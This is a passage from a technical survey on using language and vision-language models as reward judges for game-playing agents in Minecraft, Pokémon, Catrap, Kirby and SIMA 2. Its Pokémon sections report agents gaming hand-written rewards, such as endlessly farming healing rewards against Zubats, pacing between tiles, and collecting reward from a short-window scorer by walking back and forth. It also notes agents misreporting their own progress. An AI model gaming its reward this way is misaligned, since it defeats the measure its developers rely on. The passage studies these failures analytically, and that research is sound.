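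During play, the comparison network checks the current screenshot against the one from 16 steps earlier. It gives +1 if the current one is better with a probability above 0.52, −1 if the earlier one is, and 0 otherwise. It makes each comparison in both orders, and the reward is 0 unless the two results agree. The agent receives

reward = α × state score + (1 − α) × comparison

with α = 0.5, after scaling both parts to the same range.

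The team uses a task in which an agent must keep moving clockwise round a closed loop to show why a state score can be insufficient. Every step forward is progress, so the score would have to rise throughout each lap yet end where it started. No fixed score for each position can do that, and the agent trained on one failed. Comparing the current state with the one a moment earlier avoids this problem, and the agent trained on comparisons learned the task. State scores also drifted during training. The network gave markedly different scores to the same expert run after 512,000 and 942,000 training steps, while a running total of the comparisons stayed more consistent.

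The table gives success rates on the Minecraft tasks. The first column of results comes from an earlier method that learns only a state score, also from Gemini's answers.

| Task | State score only | State score and comparison | Detailed hand-written reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fight a spider | 53% | 85% | 99% |
| Milk a cow | 50% | 95% | 38% |
| Shear a sheep | 47% | 70% | 67% |
| Hunt a cow | 29% | 52% | 58% |

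Each figure comes from the best checkpoints of three training runs, with five test games each, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. The tasks are also short, since a game lasts at most 500 steps and the animal starts nearby.

Gemini chose the correct image in 76% to 82% of test pairs from these four tasks. A network trained on many imperfect answers can be more accurate than the individual answers, because some of the errors average out. Chen and colleagues tested this with a smaller vision-language model, Phi-3.5. Agents did better with the distilled comparison network than with Phi-3.5 judging every step.

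VLM-AR3L makes one comparison for every 20 steps, which is 200 times as often as Motif did. This is practical because the runs are much shorter. A million steps require 50,000 comparisons. Phi-3.5 took 0.38 seconds per comparison on a single consumer GPU, so these would take a little over five hours. Judging every step would take more than four days.

### What the copy loses

Motif's reward model reads one message at a time, and only the repeat count links its reward to the rest of the game. Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues tried to replace the count by showing the language model short sequences of play and asking it to disfavour repetition. This worked about as well as counting, but only when the small reward model also received earlier observations and the labels came from the agent's current play. With old labels and no earlier observations, performance collapsed.

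Copying the judgments also discards the large model's written reasons. In one comparison that *Motif* reproduces, Llama 2 preferred a message about a staircase and a helmet to one about solid stone, explaining that the staircase might lead deeper into the dungeon. But the message described a staircase going up. Anyone who reads the explanation can spot the mistake, but the small model is trained only on which message was preferred.

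The copy's accuracy also depends on which moments the labels cover. Removing the games with the highest scores, or with both the highest and the lowest, cut Motif's 500,000 pairs to about 100,000 but did little harm. Motif failed completely when only a few tens of thousands of pairs were left, from a still narrower range of play. ONI's ranking version also failed to learn when it drew its pairs from a list of distinct messages. Zheng and colleagues suspect that this left too few comparisons involving the blank message, which appears on most screens.

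Coverage is hardest to get when all the labels come from a fixed recording. *Training a Conditioned Video Game Agent on a VLM Annotated Dataset* (Schmid and Frosio, August 2026) uses such a recording, with 25,000 frames (about 21 minutes) of a human playing the racing game Trackmania. For every six frames, the vision-language model Qwen-3.5 estimated three probabilities, which served as rewards. These were the probabilities that the car was in the middle of the road, that it was moving forward and that it was hitting a barrier. A small network then learned to copy the driver's key presses, with the rewards from the next 1.5 seconds as an extra input. At test time, the researchers could set this input to match the behaviour they wanted. The network also learned to predict the three rewards, so it can serve as a copy of the judge that takes less compute to run.

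Schmid and Frosio checked these predictions against the car's true position and speed. The network was right about forward motion 93% of the time, but always guessing that the car was moving forward would have been right 87% of the time. It detected only 8% to 23% of the moments when the car was touching a barrier. A collision can last just a few frames, so a label every six frames may miss it, and the network's low-resolution images may not show the sparks.

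The rewards had a modest effect on the driving. The car spent 43% of its time in the middle of the road when the researchers asked for that and 37% when they asked for the opposite. But a network that imitated the driver without any labels spent 45% of its time there and touched the barriers less often than either. The requested style was clearest in the first curve and faded later in the lap, which the researchers attribute to small errors that carried the car into situations missing from the recording. They suggest letting the partly trained agent drive and having the vision-language model label the new footage, which would bring the method closer to ONI.

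## Pokémon: measuring progress in a game that lasts thousands of steps

NetHack describes many of its events in a line of text, and the Minecraft tasks above ended within 500 steps. Pokémon role-playing games last far longer and give fewer clear signs of progress. An average player takes 25 hours to finish Pokémon Red the first time, according to *The Pokémon Environment*, a page by the pokerl developers, who trained a neural network to play it.

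*Playing Pokémon Red via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pleines, Addis and colleagues, 2025) compares its agents with 30 playthroughs of roughly the first fifth of the game by skilled human players. The humans took 16,842 steps on average, each about one button press, and completed about 50 events. That is roughly one event every 330 steps, even though the count includes trainer battles and some conversations as well as turning points in the story. Between events the player walks, heals and fights wild creatures, and much of that is necessary.

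The game also requires backtracking. Near the start, the player walks from Pallet Town to Viridian City, picks up a parcel at the shop and has to carry it back to Professor Oak in Pallet Town. For hundreds of steps, this errand may look the same as an agent walking back and forth for no reason. Pleines and colleagues started their agents after the errand because it requires backtracking, and pokerl's developers also skipped it.

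### Milestone lists

Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Orak*, a benchmark of twelve video games, kept the errand in. They measure progress in Pokémon Red with twelve story flags:

- leaving the house, meeting Oak, choosing a first Pokémon and finishing a battle with the rival
- reaching Viridian City, receiving the parcel and delivering it
- getting the town map, buying a Poké Ball and catching a Pokémon
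- reaching Pewter City and beating Brock, the first gym leader

The score is the percentage of flags an agent reaches within 1,000 turns. In each turn, it presses up to five buttons or calls a tool, such as one that walks to given coordinates. GPT-5 averaged 88.9%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 83.3% and three human novices 86.1%. OpenAI's o3-mini scored zero, which means it never left the house. Park and colleagues saw that it kept walking downwards, probably because it treated that as the way out.

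Because the flags have equal weights, one run can score higher than another while being further from the badge. A player can beat Brock without getting the town map, buying a Poké Ball or catching a Pokémon. A run that does so reaches nine flags and scores 75%, while a run that collects all three extras but never gets to Pewter City reaches ten and scores 83.3%.

The speedrunning track of the PokéAgent Challenge, the Pokémon Emerald competition described earlier, times agents across fifteen milestones. The game keeps running while the agent thinks, so slow reasoning adds to its time. Six of the 22 teams with valid entries reached the last milestone, the first gym badge. The table combines competition results with the organisers' own tests, all reported by Karten and colleagues.

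| Player | Method | Time to first badge (hours:minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Best human | | 0:18 |
| Heatz | Scripts written by a language model, then reinforcement learning | 0:40 |
| Hamburg PokéRunners | Reinforcement learning | 1:15 |
| Average human | | 1:22 |
| Anthonys | Language model with pathfinding | 1:29 |
| Deepest | Gemini 2.5 Flash with pathfinding and a guidebook | 2:04 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Organisers' harness | 2:24 on average |
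| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Organisers' harness | 6:25 to 20:45 |

The ranking depends on whether one counts time or actions. Heatz won on time because its small network acted much faster, but it used 1,608 actions. Deepest finished fifth and used only 649.

Without a harness, the models of the time completed essentially none of the route. They wandered, repeated actions that had failed, or got stuck in conversations. Claude Fable 5 has since played Pokémon Sapphire from screenshots alone, in the run described at the start, though not against a clock. Karten and colleagues also connected coding tools such as Claude Code and Codex CLI to the game. These did better than a bare model but often misjudged how far they had got, so an agent's own account of its progress is a poor substitute for an outside check.

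Outside such competitions, developers have measured their runs in different units. Google reported the length of Gemini 2.5 Pro's Pokémon Blue run in hours, while Karten and colleagues list a Claude run that took 35,000 actions to complete a small section of the game and a GPT-5 run that finished Pokémon Red in 6,470 steps. An "action" or a "step" can be one button press in one project and a walk across town in another. These projects also paused the game while the model thought. Comparing the numbers directly would be little help in judging which model played better.

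The models got stuck in different ways. Claude models kept acting on false information once it had entered their context, Gemini models switched back and forth between conflicting goals, and GPT models kept following poor plans for hours or days. In all three cases a milestone counter stops rising, so developers can't use it to find out what went wrong or to determine which of the last thousand actions training should discourage.

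### Rewards written by hand

Reinforcement learning needs more frequent rewards than a dozen milestones can provide, so developers usually add rewards for things that tend to accompany progress. Pleines and colleagues used four such rewards and tested the effect of removing or changing three of them. Their agents were small networks that received the screen, a map of visited tiles, the health and level of each Pokémon, and a list of completed events.

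| Reward for | Amount | Effect of a change |
|---|---|---|
| Completing an event | +2 | No test reported |
| Visiting a new tile | +0.005 | Without it, no agent reached any milestone. With ten times as much, 4% beat the first gym leader, compared with 99% before. |
| Regaining health | 2.5 × the share of health regained, added up over the party | Without it, agents stopped healing at Pokémon Centers, and the share that beat the second gym leader fell from 27% to 7%. |
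| Gaining levels | 0.5 per level up to a party total of 22, then 0.125 | Without it, agents reached 4.6 of 7 milestones on average, up from 4.2, but caught fewer Pokémon. |

Training was unstable, and the results for the second gym leader varied so much between repeated runs that the fall from 27% to 7% could be chance. The effects of the new-tile reward are too large to be chance. Agents without it visited an average of 35 tiles, compared with more than 4,000 for the standard agent. Multiplying the reward by ten reduced the value of an event from 400 new tiles to 40, and the agent could then earn more by walking around than by preparing for a difficult battle.

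The healing reward produced the clearest exploit. When one Pokémon recovers from almost no health to full health, the agent earns nearly 2.5, more than the 2 it gets for winning a gym badge. Agents that started with Bulbasaur found a way to collect healing rewards repeatedly by fighting Zubats, bats that drain health, in a cave called Mt. Moon. Bulbasaur's Leech Seed move drained the health back, so the fight went on almost indefinitely, earning a reward at every exchange. Before Bulbasaur fainted, the agent went to a Pokémon Center to heal it for one more reward. These agents healed about 400 times per run, compared with 13 for the standard agent, and none reached the next city, while 26% reached it when the healing reward was removed.

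Other agents fought wild Pokémon near Pallet Town and went home to the player's mother, who heals the party for free. Healing is often sensible, so a judge shown only one visit would have no reason to give it a low score. The problem appears only over many visits, when the party keeps healing but the agent makes no progress in the game.

A subtler fault involved time. When Pleines and colleagues let the agent choose its first Pokémon, it consistently took Charmander, a poor choice against Brock, because Charmander was one or two button presses closer than the others. Training multiplied each future reward by 0.997 for every step of delay. Brock was more than 3,000 steps away, and

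0.997³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00012

so the +2 for beating him was worth about 0.00024 at the moment of choice. A single new tile was worth twenty times as much. The event reward was correct, but it came too late to influence the decision. A judge that recognised Squirtle as the better choice could have rewarded it immediately.

Some events need several actions in the right order. To complete one quest, the agent has to interact with three things in a character's house without leaving in between. Agents in a version with faster text and no battle animations visited the house in 71% of runs but finished the quest in 19%. Further on, a small tree blocks the third gym. To get past it, the agent has to obtain an item, use it to teach a Pokémon the move Cut, and use Cut on the tree. Pleines and colleagues concluded that learning this sequence would need another reward, and that each added reward could create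 new exploits.

The pokerl developers did add more, and their agent now finishes the game with help from scripts, which *The Pokémon Environment* lists. One script gives the agent unlimited money, one throws away unimportant items when the bag is full, and another solves the boulder puzzles. In *Results and Concluding Thoughts*, the developers say the agent has won with each script removed on its own, but they were still struggling to get a stable run with all of them off.

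Pokerl's software also clears its record of visited places from time to time during a game. The agent can then earn exploration rewards for returning to any place, whether or not the return is useful. The developers also reward the agent for being on particular maps. They like this addition least, but they don't know how to drop it while the agent can't understand the game's text. A language model used as a judge could read that text.

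Penalties are another way to discourage loops. *PokeRL* (Mudireddy and Patibandla, 2026), a separate system despite the name, trained agents on three short tasks at the start of Pokémon Red. In early tests, the agents paced between two tiles to collect movement rewards or pressed the A button endlessly. One learned to open the menu and save the game. The finished system subtracts a little reward when the agent visits a tile more than three times, and more after five visits. It also searches the last 20 actions for repeating patterns and penalises long streaks of the same button.

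The share of episodes with loops fell from 41.2% to 4.7%. Mudireddy and Patibandla counted loops by the same signs they penalised, repeated visits and repeated patterns, so this is partly a test of whether agents learn to avoid a penalty. Their agents left the house in about 65% of episodes, reached the tall grass in 60% and won the first battle in roughly half. It is hard to tell how much the reduction in loops helped, because there are no success rates for agents trained without the penalties.

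The size of a penalty also matters. Mudireddy and Patibandla's first penalties were about ten times larger than their later ones, and training collapsed. The Hamburg team, second in the PokéAgent Challenge, tried several kinds of negative reward and dropped them all because the agent played safe and stopped advancing. Its final reward function gave only positive rewards, for milestones, new places, money, healing, levels and damaging attacks.

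### Language models that check subgoals

A language model can help measure progress without seeing the game. Heatz had one divide the Emerald route into subgoals and write a short program for each to test whether the agent had achieved it. The model also wrote scripts to reach the subgoals, and revised a script or its subgoal when an attempt failed. Small networks then learned to imitate the scripts and improved on them through reinforcement learning, finding shorter routes and skipping unnecessary battles. Each test takes almost no compute to run, but it can check only conditions that the program can read from the game's state.

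*PokéAI* (Liu, Sui and colleagues, 2025) describes a three-agent design for Pokémon Red in which a language model checks whether each task is complete. A planning agent sets a task, and an execution agent carries it out. A critique agent then judges the result from the task description, the resulting game state and a summary of what the execution agent did. If the task is incomplete, the critique agent sends the execution agent back to try again. Otherwise, the planning agent sets the next task.

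Liu and colleagues give the example of a walk from coordinates (1, 5) to (6, 10), where the critique agent checks whether the player has arrived. A program could do that with one comparison. A language model would be more useful for a task like "find out why the guard won't let you through", which can't be checked with a single number. But they had built only the part of the execution agent that fights battles, so their results don't show how well the critique agent works. The battle part won 80.8% of wild encounters, compared with 86% for an experienced human.

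Karten and colleagues built a checker and used it in play. In the organisers' harness, one model directs the run and calls on others for particular jobs. A verification sub-agent independently checks whether an objective is complete, so that the run doesn't move on if the main agent is wrong about having finished. When the player is stuck, a reflection sub-agent compares the situation with map data and stored notes. Models with this harness finished the route, while the coding tools had trouble keeping track of where they were.

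That comparison is consistent with checking being helpful, but the two setups also differed in their memory and planning. Karten and colleagues don't report a run with only the verification sub-agent removed, or how often its verdicts were right. Wrong verdicts would waste the agent's time. If the sub-agent accepts an objective as complete too early, the agent may walk for hours before it discovers that it lacks an item. If the sub-agent rejects a completed objective, the agent may return to the shop for a parcel it has already collected.

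*Orak* more directly tests a related idea, a reflection step in which the model criticises its recent actions. GPT-4o scored 33.3% in Pokémon Red without it, 36.1% with it, and 38.9% with reflection and planning together. Park and colleagues conclude that reflection plays a crucial role, but they ran each setting only three times. One flag adds 8.3 points to a run's score, so the gain from reflection alone amounts to one extra flag in one of the three runs.

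Calling a checker once per subgoal takes much less compute than having it reread the record after every turn. It also gives less information, since an agent one step from the goal and an agent that is lost both get the verdict "not done yet". The PokéAI and PokéAgent designs use the verdict to decide what the agent does next, not to update the model's weights, so they provide no evidence about whether a language model's judgments could train a Pokémon agent. Agents have learned from such judgments in NetHack, where the judge compared short captions, but a Pokémon judge would have to follow errands over hundreds of steps. Mudireddy and Patibandla mention learned reward models only as future work.

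### One errand, scored three ways

In Pokémon Red, thirsty guards at the gates of Saffron City turn the player away. Vending machines at the top of Celadon City's department store sell drinks. Suppose an agent has already explored Celadon, moved on, and now meets a guard. It walks 300 steps back to Celadon, buys a drink, walks 300 steps to the gate, and gives the guard the drink.

The table compares three rewards for this errand: a milestone counter, the new-tile reward of Pleines and colleagues, and a judge that estimates the agent's chance of getting into Saffron. The counter uses pokerl's map of the game's quests, which includes both getting the drink and delivering it. The judge's reward is the change from one estimate to the next, and the estimates are made up for this example.

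| Part of the errand | Milestone counter | New-tile reward | Judge's estimate | Judge's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent understands the guard and turns back | 0 | 0 | 0.40 → 0.70 | +0.30 |
| Walk to Celadon | 0 | 0 | 0.70 → 0.75 | +0.05 |
| Buying the drink | +1 | 0 | 0.75 → 0.90 | +0.15 |
| Walk back to the gate | 0 | 0 | 0.90 → 0.95 | +0.05 |
| Giving the drink to the guard | +1 | 0 | 0.95 → 1.00 | +0.05 |

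The milestone counter gets the order right but gives no reward for the decision to turn back, which was the difficult part. A list of gym badges would give no reward for the whole errand. The new-tile reward also stays at zero, while an agent that ignored the guard and wandered over 200 unexplored tiles would earn +1. PokeRL's penalty for repeated visits could make the errand's score negative, because the round trip adds two visits to each tile and the agent may have crossed them before.

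The judge gives its largest reward for turning back because this agent often fails to work out what the guard wants. It gives little reward for the walk itself, since an agent that has set off for the store usually gets there.

Scoring the errand this way requires knowing that the guard wants a drink and where to buy one. A large language model used as the judge may have learned this from game guides, but guides can also mislead. Karten and colleagues found that access to Pokémon wikis sometimes made their agent worse, because it found contradictory information or followed advice for a different version of the game. They left wiki access out of their baselines.

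The judge also needs the conversation with the guard at the gate. By the time the agent reaches Celadon, it is 300 steps old, and a judge given only the last 50 steps would see the agent walking away from its goal through places it had already visited. A summary would be enough if it recorded what the guard said.

Even when the judge can see the conversation, it has to infer why the agent is walking west, because an agent that has misread its map could take the same route. The agent's written reasoning helps, but an agent with a false memory will describe its plan just as confidently, so the judge should compare the reasoning with what the guard said.

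Finally, the judge has to know what is in the agent's bag. Screenshots show this only when the agent opens the menu, and the interface in the PokéAgent speedrunning track gives agents the party's health and levels but not the items. If the agent bought a drink on its first visit to Celadon and forgot about it, going back to buy another wastes 600 steps.

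## Game Boy puzzles: scoring a short window every fifteen steps

PokéAI and the PokéAgent harness use a model's verdicts to decide what the agent does next. *Rank-Then-Act* (Maksyuta, Bredis and colleagues, 2026) trains agents on two other Game Boy games, Catrap and Kirby, with a vision-language model's verdicts as the only reward. Catrap is a puzzle game in which players often trap themselves and have to reverse their moves. In Kirby, a platform game, the task is to reach the first boss. An attempt lasts at most 64 steps, so the tasks are far shorter than a Pokémon game.

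The judge receives recent screenshots in random order and, without a list of milestones, ranks them from earliest to latest. The agent earns a high reward when the ranking matches the screenshots' actual order.

### Learning to order shuffled frames

The idea comes from Generative Value Learning (GVL), which Ma, Hejna and colleagues (2024) introduced for robot videos in *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners*. They took 30 frames from a video and asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, with no extra training, to describe each frame and estimate what percentage of the task was complete. When the frames were in their original order, the model's estimates rose steadily for almost any video, including those of failures. Later frames usually do show more progress, so the model could give plausible estimates without examining the images closely.

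Shuffling the frames removes this shortcut, but a fully shuffled set may have two sensible orders, because a video of a drawer opening looks like a video of a drawer closing played backwards. Ma and colleagues therefore kept the first frame in place and told the model that it showed 0% completion.

The GVL paper tested its progress estimates by measuring how well their order matched the real order of the frames. In a video of an expert, progress should rise with time, so a good judge should score close to 1. On one large robot dataset, GVL averaged 0.74, while asking about each frame separately gave −0.08. The paper also classed a run as a failure if it scored below 0.5. This was right 71% of the time on a set of simulated robot runs, about half of which had succeeded.

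In its first stage, Rank-Then-Act trains a model to put frames from a video of expert play in order. The first frame stays in place and the rest are shuffled. The model writes a short description of each shuffled frame and ranks it, with higher ranks for later frames. A program compares the ranks with the real order and turns the agreement into a reward between −1 and 1, which GRPO trains the model to increase. An answer that the program can't read gets −1. The video's timestamps give the correct order, so nobody has to label the frames.

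The training videos included human playthroughs of Catrap's first eight levels and 70 YouTube playthroughs of other Game Boy games. Before training, the model's rankings barely correlated with the real order (−0.10 to 0.04 on the eight levels). Training on level 4 raised the correlation on that level to 0.91. Transfer to other levels varied widely. A scorer trained on level 2 reached 0.82 on level 1 but only 0.02 on level 5. The scorer trained on the YouTube videos, which included neither Catrap nor Kirby, had correlations between 0.18 and 0.75.

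### Turning the order into a reward

In the second stage, the scorer no longer changes, and the agent starts to play. In the main experiments, the agent is Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model with about 7 billion parameters. After every 15 steps, and again when an attempt ends, the scorer receives the last 15 frames, with the oldest first and the other 14 shuffled. The scorer ranks them, and the reward is the Spearman correlation between its ranks and the real order, averaged over two shuffles of the same frames. All remaining steps earn 0.

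Spearman correlation measures how well two rankings agree, from 1 for the same order to −1 for exactly the reverse. When there are no ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of frames and d is the difference between a frame's rank and its real position. Suppose the agent walks steadily towards the exit and the scorer ranks five frames 1, 3, 2, 4, 5, with one neighbouring pair swapped. The differences are 0, 1, −1, 0 and 0, and their squares add up to 2:

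ρ = 1 − (6 × 2) / (5 × 24) = 0.9

If the agent instead walks towards the exit, turns round and ends up behind where it started, the scorer might rank the frames 2, 4, 5, 3, 1. The squared differences are then 1, 4, 4, 1 and 16, which add up to 26:

ρ = 1 − (6 × 26) / (5 × 24) = −0.3

Maksyuta and colleagues give two real examples of this contrast. A trained scorer gave 0.77 to a stretch of play that led towards the end of a level and −0.04 to one in which the character paced back and forth.

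The reward depends only on the order of the frames, so the scorer doesn't need accurate percentages. But the reward also doesn't measure how much the value changes, so an agent that crosses half the level in 15 steps and one that moves forward a few tiles can both earn 1.

### What the scoring costs

Each agent trained for 57,600 game steps. Querying the scorer every 15 steps gives 3,840 windows, and scoring two shuffles of each takes 7,680 calls. Queries at the end of attempts add some more. If every attempt ran to the 64-step limit, there would be 900 attempts with five queries each, or 9,000 calls at two calls per query. Scoring after every step would take 115,200 calls.

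The regular windows don't overlap, so the scorer reads each frame about twice, once per shuffle. If it scored a 15-frame window after every step, it would read most frames about 30 times. It also writes 14 descriptions per call, which is nearly two for every step of the game. Maksyuta and colleagues don't give the scorer's size, so we can't calculate the grading ratio from these counts.

Each scorer was trained for 200 to 400 updates, and 200 updates took about two hours on four H100 GPUs, or eight GPU-hours. Training an agent took up to 24 hours on one H100, including the time spent on scoring. One scorer can be used for several agents and levels, so in a large project its training is a small part of the total GPU time.

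Even with only one query every 15 steps, a 24-hour run averages 1.5 seconds per game step. In NetHack, agents scored by small distilled judges ran for two billion steps in less time, although those agents were also much smaller. Rank-Then-Act avoids a new round of distillation for each game but runs a vision-language model throughout the agent's training. Maksyuta and colleagues list the resulting delay as a limitation and suggest distilled scorers as one remedy.

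### Results on Catrap and Kirby

The table shows how often the trained agents completed each task. One alternative rewards similarity between the current screen and a picture of the finished task. Another trains a network without a language model to put frames from the same game videos in order. The last row uses the true success reward, which the agent receives only when it completes the task. The figures after ± are standard deviations across training runs.

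| Reward used in training | Catrap level 2 | Catrap level 4 | Catrap level 6 | Kirby |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-Then-Act | 100% ± 0 | 72% ± 35 | 32% ± 27 | 7% ± 9 |
| GVL, with the untrained scorer | 47% ± 25 | 0% | 4% ± 8 | 0% |
| GVL, with Gemini 3.1 | 27% ± 9 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Similarity to a finished screen | 40% ± 28 | 16% ± 20 | 8% ± 16 | 0% |
| Ordering network without a language model | 60% ± 28 | 20% ± 0 | 13% ± 9 | Not tested |
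| True success | 50% ± 22 | 7% ± 9 | 20% ± 0 | 40% ± 28 |

Agents rewarded only for finishing a level did worse on Catrap than agents trained with Rank-Then-Act, which gives feedback during every attempt. This is probably because an agent that hasn't yet finished a level gets no reward, and 900 attempts leave little time to finish one by luck. Rank-Then-Act's advantage is clear on levels 2 and 4, but on level 6 the gap between 32% and 20% is smaller than the variation between runs.

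On Kirby, training with the true success reward gave a 40% success rate, compared with 7% for the scorer's reward. The 7% may come from a single success. One success in 15 attempts, spread over three training runs, would give the reported 7% ± 9, although Maksyuta and colleagues describe the table as an average over five runs. The scorer's reward also had a correlation of only 0.13 with the success rate during training on Kirby, compared with 0.76 on level 2 and 0.87 on level 4. Kirby's moving background may partly explain this. In one example, a scorer trained on a different level gave a score of just 0.15 to a stretch in which Kirby clearly advanced.

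Further tests, with three training runs each, suggest that much of the scorer's skill is general, such as detecting how each picture differs from the starting picture, and that it needs little knowledge of Catrap. With a scorer trained on the YouTube collection, agents completed level 2 every time, even though its rankings of expert play on that level had a correlation of only 0.31 with the real order. With a scorer trained on simulated robot arms, agents succeeded 87% of the time on level 4 and 53% on level 6, at least as good as the main results. With one trained on videos of people assembling sofas, the figures were 7% and 20%.

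GVL's weak results fit what others have found about untrained models. *OpenGVL* (Budzianowski, Wiśnios and colleagues, 2025) repeated the ordering test on four robot datasets. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored between −0.05 and 0.14, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored between 0.33 and 0.97. But a weak model can't fully explain the Game Boy results, because GVL with the newer Gemini 3.1 also failed on every task except level 2.

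Part of the difficulty may be asking the model to write numbers. *TOPReward* (Chen, Harrison and colleagues, 2026) tested another way to get a progress estimate from an untrained model. The method shows the model the video up to some point, states that the robot completes the task, and measures the probability that the model's next word is "True". On a large collection of robot videos, this raised the ordering score of the open model Qwen3-VL-8B from 0.22 with GVL to 0.87. The model doesn't have to write anything, which saves compute, but it must process a separate stretch of video for each estimate. On Gemini 2.5 Pro the method scored 0.43, below GVL's 0.57, possibly because Google's interface adds chat formatting around the prompt.

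### Window length, frequency and shuffles

Maksyuta and colleagues varied the window length, the number of steps between queries and the number of shuffles, one at a time, on Catrap level 2. The table gives the success rate and the number of training updates the agent needed. Each update uses 256 game steps, so we can also estimate the number of scorer calls, excluding the extra queries at the end of attempts.

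| Setting | Success | Updates needed | Scorer calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard: 15 frames, every 15 steps, 2 shuffles | 100% | 37 ± 11 | 1,300 |
| 5 frames | 73% | 65 ± 13 | 2,200 |
| 25 frames | 100% | 43 ± 6 | 1,500 |
| Every 5 steps | 100% | 176 ± 77 | 18,000 |
| Every 25 steps | 100% | 129 ± 84 | 2,600 |
| 1 shuffle | 100% | 144 ± 63 | 2,500 |
| 4 shuffles | 93% | 123 ± 84 | 8,400 |

By these figures, cutting back on grading didn't save compute. Using one shuffle halved the calls per window, but the agent needed almost four times as many updates, so total calls roughly doubled. Querying every 25 steps had a similar effect. In both cases the agent also had to play much longer, so running it took more compute too.

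The evidence for this is thin, though. Maksyuta and colleagues say only that they averaged over multiple runs, and averages such as 65.33 and 128.67 updates suggest three runs for most settings. Results vary widely between runs. All three comparisons also use the same result for the standard setting, so a few lucky runs there would make every alternative look worse. It is easier to believe that the 5-frame window is worse, because it also lowered the success rate. With that window and a query every 15 steps, the scorer never received two-thirds of the frames.

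The best schedule may also depend on the agent. In another test, the team scored each attempt only once, at the end, using frames from the whole attempt. This takes one query for a full-length attempt instead of five. The vision-language agent's success rate fell to 33% on level 2 and to zero on levels 4 and 6. A small neural network trained the same way completed levels 2 and 4 every time, compared with 79% and 27% of the time when it received a reward every 15 steps.

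### Going round in circles

A scorer that sees only a short window can reward an agent for making no overall progress. Suppose a character walks 15 tiles to the right and then 15 tiles back. In a window that covers only the return trip, the oldest frame shows the character far to the right, and each later frame differs from it a little more. A scorer that sorts frames by how different they look from the oldest one will get the order right and give a reward of 1. It will also give 1 for the trip out, so the agent can collect reward indefinitely by walking back and forth.

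A scorer that recognised the exit on the right would give the return trip −1 instead. Stage-one training does little to favour this better scorer, because experts mostly move towards the goal. In their videos, a frame that looks more different from the start is usually closer to the end, so sorting frames by either measure earns a high reward.

Maksyuta and colleagues tested how window length affects rewards on recordings with loops. They made the recordings by joining forward and reversed pieces of expert videos, so that the action was repeatedly undone. The videos showed a simulated robot arm opening a door and an object moving through a maze. They divided the recordings into windows of different lengths, took the same number of frames from each window, and added up the rewards.

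With one-second windows, the total kept rising through the loops, although the loops achieved nothing. With windows of about three to five seconds, the total levelled off or fell. Longer windows mixed forward and backward movement, and their rewards were close to zero. When the loops ended and the expert finished the task, the total rose sharply at every window length.

The test shows that the window has to be long enough to contain any loop a developer wants to catch. A 15-step window can expose a character pacing between a few tiles, but a 300-step circuit in Pokémon would look like steady walking. A judge could cover the circuit by sampling frames from a longer period, but it might then give a low score to a necessary errand, because the character also ends up back where it started. The test used existing recordings, so it doesn't show whether an agent would learn to exploit a short window.

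One possible remedy is to give the judge a fixed reference outside the window. *Rank-Then-Act* uses the oldest frame in each window as the starting point, so the starting point moves along with the agent. *SOLE-R1* (2026), which describes a progress judge for robots, adds the first frame of the run and the judge's previous estimate to every window. Its developers sometimes leave out the previous estimate during training so that the judge doesn't just repeat it. With the first frame included, a judge can at least detect that the agent is back where it began.

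### A walk into a dead end

A scorer can also reward movement in the wrong direction. Maksyuta and colleagues used an insufficiently trained scorer from another level on Catrap level 3. The character walked left into a dead end, and the scorer gave the walk 0.66, close to the 0.77 for the successful stretch of play described earlier. The frames were easy to order because the character kept moving the same way. To give a low score, the scorer would have had to detect that the route was blocked.

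More training may reduce such mistakes but doesn't remove them. On the simulated robot tasks, the method sometimes gave high scores to movements that looked plausible but failed. Adding a classifier, which compared the agent's behaviour with the expert's, improved the results on those tasks.

Rewards can also rise when attempts are too short to succeed. In one experiment, the team ended every attempt after 15 steps and gave the reward at that point. The rewards rose steadily, but the success rate didn't, because the agent couldn't finish the level in 15 steps. It began to succeed when the software started new attempts from the final position of the best earlier one.

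These failures are hard to detect with the usual test of a frame-ordering judge, which uses videos of successful experts. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared 27 judges on 1,117 videos of real robots, including failures and setbacks. On the successful runs, the scores from GVL, now running on Gemini 3.8 Flash, had a correlation of 0.79 with elapsed time. But GVL detected only 42% of the moments when the robot lost progress, and only 17% of the losses it reported were real. A program that ignored the video and returned the elapsed time would have a correlation of 1 and detect no losses.

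The prompting method also affected the results. When Liang and colleagues asked Gemini 3.8 Flash to compare two frames at a time, it detected 38% of the losses, and 29% of the losses it reported were real. When they gave it the whole sequence in order, it detected only 20% of the losses, but 69% of the losses it reported were real.

Another test is to play an expert video backwards and check whether the judge's estimates fall. *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does this for a judge that compares pairs of frames. The test would expose a judge that treats any steady change as progress. It wouldn't cover every setback, because a robot dropping a cup doesn't look like a reversed video of a robot picking one up.

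## Three-dimensional games: one rating for a whole recording

Google DeepMind trained SIMA 2, an agent for three-dimensional video games, using a judge that waits until an attempt ends before scoring it (SIMA Team, 2025). Such a judge can check whether the agent's walking led anywhere, while a judge that scores 15 frames at a time can reward the agent for walking in circles. The agent receives the picture on the screen and operates a virtual keyboard and mouse, but gets no coordinates, inventories or other facts from the game's memory.

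Commercial games rarely expose such facts, which also makes it hard to reward an agent for playing them. For some tasks, the team wrote programs that look for text on the screen, such as a pop-up. Each program takes work to write and can detect only events that leave a recognisable sign on the screen. For other tasks, five people watched each recording and judged whether the agent had succeeded, which costs more. A model that can judge video could provide rewards in a new game without custom programs or human judges.

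### Tasks, play and ratings

The self-improvement loop uses three Gemini models:

1. A task setter looks at the current state of the game and gives the agent an instruction that it can probably carry out from there.
2. The agent plays. It is a version of Gemini Flash-Lite that the team trained mostly on recordings of human play.
3. A reward model watches the video of the attempt and rates it from 0 to 100.
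4. The agent trains on the scored recordings, and the loop starts again.

Google DeepMind's announcement, also titled *SIMA 2* (2025), describes the scored recordings as a bank of experience for training later generations of the agent. The task setter can also use the scores to assign more practice in skills the agent lacks. Neither the paper nor the announcement explains how a score affects training. The agent might imitate only the successful attempts or learn from all of them, weighted by score.

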